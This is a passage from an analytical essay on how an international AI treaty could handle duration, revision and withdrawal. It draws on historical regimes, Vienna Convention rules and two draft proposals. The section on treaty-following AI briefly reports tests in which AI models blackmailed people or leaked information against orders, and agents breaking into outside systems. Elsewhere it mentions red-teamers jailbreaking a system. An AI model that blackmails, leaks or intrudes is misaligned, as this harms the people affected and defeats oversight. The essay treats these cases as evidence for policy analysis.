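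Germany joined the convention in 1994, and France, Japan and Britain followed by 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement but has never ratified it or joined the convention, although the changes met most of its objections. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law, and within days the American subsidiary of a Canadian company applied to mine in the Pacific. Rewriting a treaty to win over a powerful state doesn't guarantee that the state will join.

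### What carries over to chips and AI models

| Agreement | Who gained the ability | What they could do without the regime | What governments rewrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELSAT | Europe slowly, then private satellite and cable companies | Little in 1971, much more from the late 1980s | Votes and management in 1971, ownership in 2001 |
| Nuclear supply | India | Build reactors and bombs, but with too little uranium | A central rule, for India alone |
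| COCOM | Computer makers outside the group | Sell freely to communist states | The lists from 1989, then the veto |
| Seabed mining | A few more states, but the industrial countries still led | The industrial countries could mine under their own laws | Most of the mining rules |

Only the changes to COCOM's lists and INTELSAT's last years closely followed the spread of technical ability. The United States also supported better terms for states that could not have forced it to, in 1971 because it wanted members for a telephone network and in 2008 because it wanted a partner against China. A forecast for an AI treaty based only on chips and test scores would miss changes of this kind.

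**INTELSAT.** The leader in a technology can get a quick agreement by promising to revisit the terms later, and the United States could do the same with AI. Its partners should then make sure that delays do not keep the first terms in place for years. INTELSAT's voting formula would be harder to copy. Votes followed use, so the American share could fall as other countries made more calls, without a new dispute over each change. INTELSAT wanted more calls, but if votes in an AI treaty followed the number of chips, a party could gain influence by building more of what the treaty is meant to limit.

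**Nuclear supply.** A coalition of chip suppliers would probably face the same pressure to make an exception for a large, friendly customer. A rival supplier could then demand an exception for its own friend, as China in effect did for Pakistan. But chip suppliers would keep more leverage over an outsider, because AI chips go out of date within several years, while a reactor runs for decades. India managed for the 34 years between its first nuclear test and its exemption.

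**COCOM.** Limits expressed as computing performance go out of date quickly. In 1996 the United States required a licence to sell computers capable of more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. By January 2002 it had raised that limit to 190,000 million, about 27 times as high, mainly because ordinary computers had become much faster. An AI treaty's thresholds for chips would need similar updates. But advanced AI chips still depend on a handful of firms, whereas by 1989 companies in many countries could assemble a business computer from parts on the open market. Controls on those chips could therefore last longer than COCOM's controls on computers did, though they give no protection once a developer has published a model's weights.

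**Seabed mining.** States without frontier AI developers could use their majority at the United Nations to adopt a strict AI treaty. The United States and China could then stay out and wait for better terms, as the industrial states did after the seabed mining rules were adopted in 1982. Those states waited twelve years, which did little damage because no company was mining the deep seabed commercially. AI developers would keep training larger models during such a wait, so a treaty revised after twelve years might prevent very little.

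## Writing the clauses on duration, revision and withdrawal

A party that has grown stronger will want new terms, and the treaty's text determines how it can ask for them and what it loses by leaving. If the drafters write nothing about revision or withdrawal, the default rules of general treaty law apply. These rules make treaties hard to change, which suits a border agreement better than a cap on AI training.

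### What the law provides when the text is silent

The Vienna Convention contains the default rules for amending treaties (FCDO, 1980). Under Article 39, the parties can amend a treaty by agreement. If there are more than two parties, Article 40 lets all of them take part in the negotiations, but a party that rejects the amendment keeps the old terms. Suppose 30 of 33 parties ratify a higher cap on training runs. They would still be obliged to the other three to stay under the lower cap, so they could not use the higher one and the amendment would be worth little.

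Article 41 lets some parties change the treaty among themselves, provided the change does not harm the others or defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could therefore agree on a stricter cap for themselves, but not a looser one.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the others consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party withdrawing on either ground must give at least 12 months' notice. Omitting an exit clause therefore doesn't clearly ban withdrawal, because the parties can still argue about what they meant.

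Two other defaults could surprise the drafter of an AI treaty, who can change either one with a sentence in the text. Under Article 44, a party can normally withdraw only from the whole treaty, so a government that wants to leave the cap has to give up the inspections too, even if it would gladly keep them. Under Article 55, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. By the same logic, if a treaty needed China to enter into force and China later left, the cap would probably still bind the United States until it also gave notice.

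### Whether a power shift is a legal excuse

A government can also try to leave by pleading that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Article 62 allows withdrawal on this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. The plea fails if the government's own breach caused the change.

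The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of locks and dams on the Danube. In May 1992 Hungary ended the treaty at six days' notice. It argued, among other things, that socialist economic integration had disappeared, that the project had become less profitable, and that scientists knew more about its environmental effects.

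The court rejected the plea. It found that the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, and that the fall in expected profits had not transformed the obligations. It also found that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty's clauses allowed the parties to adapt to it. The court added that such a plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

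A shift in power between the parties to an AI treaty would almost certainly fail the same test, because governments that negotiate about AI expect the gap between them to change. A cap of 10^24 FLOP also imposes the same obligation on a state after it catches up as before, even though the state then gives up more by obeying it.

Finke suggests a stronger case, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the parties. The absence of such a rival could well have been an essential basis of the parties' consent. But drafters worry about this possibility from the start, so a party could hardly claim that nobody foresaw it. Stating the assumption in the preamble would help prove that it was essential, but would also prove that the parties had considered the possibility of a rival, so a separate clause for this case is safer.

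The plea is also slow. If another party objects and they cannot settle the matter within a year, Article 66 provides for conciliation, which produces a non-binding report. Even conciliation would not be available between the United States and China, the two most important parties, because the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention and China made a reservation against Article 66.

### A fixed or an unlimited term

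| Agreement | Duration | Notice for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate | Unlimited | 12 months, but not in the first 3 years |
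| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years |

Most of these terms appear in Finke's survey, though it mistakenly gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of the agreements in the survey lists specific events that would end it for everyone. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

A fixed term is easy to verify, since nobody can dispute that a date has arrived. It should also make signing easier, because governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last. The drawback is that a company expecting no renewal can buy chips and prepare a huge training run to start as soon as the term ends, and opponents of the limits know when to lobby.

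The length of a treaty's term matters less than what happens when the parties cannot agree on whether to extend it. Any party can end a treaty that lapses unless everyone renews it, and any party can keep alive a treaty that continues unless everyone agrees to end it, though not necessarily keep the others in it. As a middle course, drafters can have the treaty renew automatically unless a set share of the parties object. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

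### Reviews and adjustable limits

A scheduled review lets a dissatisfied party ask for changes, as Japan did in the naval talks of 1930, before it threatens to leave. Scher and colleagues propose a review every three years, rather than every five as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, because AI changes faster. But the review conference in their draft cannot change the treaty's text, so it may produce only a record of complaints.

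Some limits need to change more often than that. If developers learn to train the same model with *g* times less computation each year, a cap on training computation that starts at *C* has to fall to *C* / *g*^*t* after *t* years to keep prohibiting the same models. A treaty could include this formula so that the cap falls automatically.

The difficulty is setting the value of *g*. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In three years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.7 × 10^23 at the slow end and 6.7 × 10^21 at the fast end. The lower figure is below the level at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft. With a formula, the parties therefore argue about how to measure progress rather than about the cap itself, which is still an improvement if they trust whoever measures it.

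A treaty can instead let a technical body set the threshold, as in the MIRI draft, where the Executive Council keeps a veto. The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting two thirds of its parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on its list. Their decision binds the parties that voted against it. This worked for refrigerants, where faster cuts seldom threatened any country's security. In an AI treaty, a new threshold could remove one state's lead, and that state would not regard the change as merely technical.

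### Exit clauses and the length of notice

Arms treaties commonly let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Other members can dispute its reasons, as many did with North Korea, but they cannot veto the withdrawal. The clause still has some value, because the withdrawing government must usually say what the events are, and some treaties require it to explain them to the UN Security Council.

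Drafters can add firmer conditions on withdrawal. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is in an armed conflict when its withdrawal notice period ends remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could delay a state's exit until inspectors have accounted for all its chips.

Parties that stay in a treaty want long notice of withdrawal so that they can prepare, but a party that leaves wants short notice because it may be leaving to meet a danger. Finke starts from the needs of a party facing a new rival, an outsider that used to be far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest frontier site so far took about four months to build, so a party that gives four months' notice when construction starts is free to train by the time the data centre is ready.

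Finke compares this four-month notice period with those in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in a 2010 study of withdrawal clauses. It is at the 28th percentile, so roughly 60 of the agreements require longer notice. Short notice is normal for arms control, as the table above shows. But a notice period based on construction times will need revising if companies learn to build faster, or if a smaller site becomes enough.

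### What a rising state will accept

Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that high exit costs are a greater burden for a state that expects to grow stronger, because it could later have threatened to leave to get better terms. Before joining, such a state will therefore often ask for a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out, such as a withdrawal clause, an expiry date or an agreement that is not legally binding.

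In the earlier bargaining example, State B receives 40 a year under a ten-year treaty and expects that from the fourth year it could get 45 a year by leaving. If B can leave freely, it can count on at least 45 in each of the last seven years. If leaving would be ruinous, B stays at 40 and gets 35 less in total. State A can make up for this by giving B 43.5 a year from the start, or it can keep exit easy and accept that B will probably demand better terms in the fourth year.

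Meyer uses the argument to explain several patterns. States with poor records of compliance sometimes join agreements as readily as states with good ones, weak agreements often become stricter over time, and agreements among many states are more often easy to leave than agreements between two. These patterns have other possible explanations. For instance, a government that does not intend to comply has little reason to worry about how hard an agreement is to leave.

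Both leading states could see themselves as rising in AI, the United States because of automated research and China because of its growing chip industry. Both would then want an easy exit, and they might sign only a short or non-binding agreement. That could still be useful if they tightened it later, but developers might reach the dangerous capability before then.

Research on international organisations also suggests that founders of unequal strength write vetoes or exit rights into the founding treaty more often than equals do. Either protects a member from decisions it dislikes. The MIRI draft would give the United States and China a veto and the right to leave, while most other members would get only the right to leave, under severe conditions.

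### Two proposals for an AI treaty

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed members | NATO members and China | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| Duration | Five years, with two more if the parties agree | Unlimited |
| Decision to relax the limits | The parties, on a proposal from a new organisation | The technical body, subject to the Council's veto, or the Council itself |
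| Grounds for exit | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a departing state keeps | Its chips and data centres | No large clusters or advanced chipmaking equipment |
| Treatment afterwards | Ordinary diplomatic and economic pressure | Sabotage or military strikes if it pursues superintelligence |

Finke postpones the decision on when to relax the limits because nobody yet knows how to define "safe enough". A condition can look satisfied when it isn't. In one test that Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

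If the limits end only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep them could cause an accident on purpose. A council of experts could judge the risk, but governments might not accept its verdict on something so important. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would therefore use the five years to work out conditions that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. This is a sensible way to plan research, but it leaves the hardest negotiation until just before the treaty expires, when any party can end it by refusing to agree.

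Finke would omit the exit clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used, so it is a poor precedent for omitting one.

Article XV of the MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. During the 12 months of notice, the departing state must help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either move its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

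The timing of that duty matters because, under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty unless the text says otherwise, but it keeps any obligations that have already arisen. If the chips are still in place when the year ends, the other parties can argue that the duty arose before the state left and still binds it. A sentence stating that the duty survives withdrawal would settle the point.

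### If someone catches up in the third year

Suppose either treaty has been in force for 30 months when the balance of power shifts. As before, assume a data centre takes at least four months to build and a frontier training run takes three.

| | Finke's terms | The MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Next scheduled negotiation | At expiry, month 60 | At the review, month 36 |
| Exit if a party gives notice at once | Month 34, with its chips | Month 42, without its large clusters |
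| First model trained after that exit | Month 37 | None, if the others enforce the removal |
| First model from an outsider that starts building at once | Month 37 | Month 37, unless the coalition stops it |

If China's chip industry grew so much that its government came to expect to do better in an open race, China could leave within four months under Finke's terms or wait for the treaty to expire. The United States would know this and have good reason to offer concessions well before month 60.

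Under the MIRI draft, China could raise its complaint at the review in month 36, but the United States could refuse any amendment. If China expects to lose its large clusters if it withdraws, it cannot credibly threaten to do so, and the terms stay the same. But this depends on whether the coalition would take chips from a nuclear power. China could also expel the inspectors, keep its chips and finish a training run in three months, well before the one-year notice period ended. The draft penalizes lawful withdrawal so heavily that a government determined to race would do better to break the treaty openly.

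Under Finke's terms, a party that gives four months' notice on the day an outsider starts building can finish its own model in the same month as the outsider. If the party takes three months to detect the outsider's site, it finishes three months after the outsider. Four months' notice is therefore only just short enough, even with perfect monitoring.

The MIRI draft relies on stopping the outsider. The coalition would have seven months for sanctions, sabotage or a strike, minus the time it took to find the site. If that failed, the United States and China could raise the cap for everyone by agreeing in the Executive Council, without waiting for a notice period to end. A quick change would be harder with Finke's 33 members unless the text provided for it.

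Finke's terms are easier to sign, and suit governments that are worried about AI but not convinced that a race would be fatal. The MIRI terms make sense if the main parties believe that one successful project could kill everyone. A drafter who is unsure could combine parts of both, with a five-year term that renews by default, six months' notice of withdrawal, and inspections that continue after a party leaves. An emergency clause like the one in the naval treaty of 1930 could let parties exceed the cap in proportion to an outsider's build-up. Parties would then not have to leave because of an outsider, which removes Finke's main reason for such short notice.

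### Devices that hold parties to their word

A state's promise is more believable if the state gains less by breaking it. Several proposed mechanisms try to reduce that gain by limiting what a state could do with its AI after leaving the treaty or cheating.

| Device | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in third countries | Commercial data centres abroad | Placing them there as a pledge to treaty partners |
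| Jointly held keys | Shared control of some Cold War missiles | AI chips that need several governments' approval to run |
| Treaty-following AI | Models trained to follow a company's written principles | Agents that refuse orders that would breach a treaty |
| Duties that outlast membership | Investment treaties that protect existing investors for years after they end | Inspections of AI chips after withdrawal |

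**Chips in third countries.** Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving important AI infrastructure to other countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. This would take only ordinary technology, but the politics would be harder. A small host might be afraid to seize a superpower's chips, while one willing to do so would have great influence over both sides. Neither the United States nor China would want to move its military computing abroad, so the arrangement would cover only part of each country's strength.

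**Jointly held keys.** The same paper describes switches inside large clusters that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. In a softer version, new chips would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences. Shared control has a precedent in the Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963, which needed both a British and an American key, although those two countries were allies.

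Rivals would worry that the other side might use its kill switch during a crisis, or that a hacker might trigger it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips it sold to China, and the company replied that its chips contained no kill switches. Expiring licences are less drastic than a permanent shutdown because the parties can reverse a mistake. The licences would affect only new chips, so a state that left the treaty could keep using its older stock for several years.

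*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy AI agents that follow orders except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. Inspectors might then need to see less of what a government does with its agents. The agents might also strengthen promises to share the benefits of AI. A leading state could otherwise abandon such a promise once its lead became large, but agents built to honour it might make the commitment "nearly irrevocable".

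The article calls its proposal a framework to explore. Companies already train models on written principles, and Scale AI reportedly trained one military model, Defense Llama, on material that included the laws of war. But no AI agent is publicly known to enforce a treaty between rival states.

Reliability is an obvious problem. *Treaty-Following AI* itself cites tests in which models blackmailed people or leaked information, often despite direct orders not to, and OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026. The other parties would also have to check that a government really used the treaty-following version and had no copy in reserve that would obey orders to break the treaty, which would require much of the inspection the idea was meant to avoid.

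Treaty-following AI would also do little to prevent withdrawal, because an agent that faithfully follows a treaty would also follow its exit clause. Once a state had given notice and waited four months, the treaty would no longer give the agent grounds to refuse a large training run. Such agents could make it harder for members to cheat, but drafters would still have to decide how long the treaty binds members.

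Treaty duties that continue after a state withdraws need no new technology. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back material and equipment from a buyer that ends its safeguards agreement. An AI treaty could likewise let suppliers reclaim chips that a state was able to buy because it was a member, and let inspectors keep visiting for several years after it leaves. A departing state might refuse, but the other members would then have an early warning and a clear legal complaint.

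### A checklist for handling a demand to renegotiate

The other parties could work through these steps when a member asks for new terms.

1. **Establish what the government has actually done.** A request for talks, a proposed amendment and a notice of withdrawal have different legal effects. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke a notice of withdrawal until it takes effect, so talks remain worthwhile to the last day.
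2. **Count the chips immediately.** The party remains bound during its notice period, and inspectors will have less access afterwards.
3. **Find out what changed.** The cause may be a stronger chip industry, an unexpectedly heavy burden, an outsider or a new faction in government. Better terms are unlikely to satisfy a faction that wants no treaty at all.
4. **Estimate whether the party would be better off outside.** If it would not, the others can refuse a larger share and still fix any rule that works badly.
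5. **Look for a change that needs no amendment.** The technical body may be able to adjust a threshold within weeks, while a new text could take years to ratify.
6. **If an outsider is the cause, deal with the outsider.** The parties can put pressure on it together or raise the cap for everyone for a limited time.
7. **Avoid concessions that speed up the shift.** Access to medical AI or a share of revenue is safer to give than chipmaking equipment, which would strengthen the party's next demand.
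8. **Ask for something in return.** Longer notice or continued inspections after exit would make the new terms last longer.
9. **Keep other disputes out of the talks.** Such a link helped to keep the revised treaty on conventional forces in Europe from entering into force.
10. **Answer legal claims in writing.** If the party pleads changed circumstances, the others should object within the three months that Article 65 normally allows.
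11. **Prepare for failure before the notice runs out.** Governments should agree early on which exports they would stop and whether they would keep the cap among themselves.
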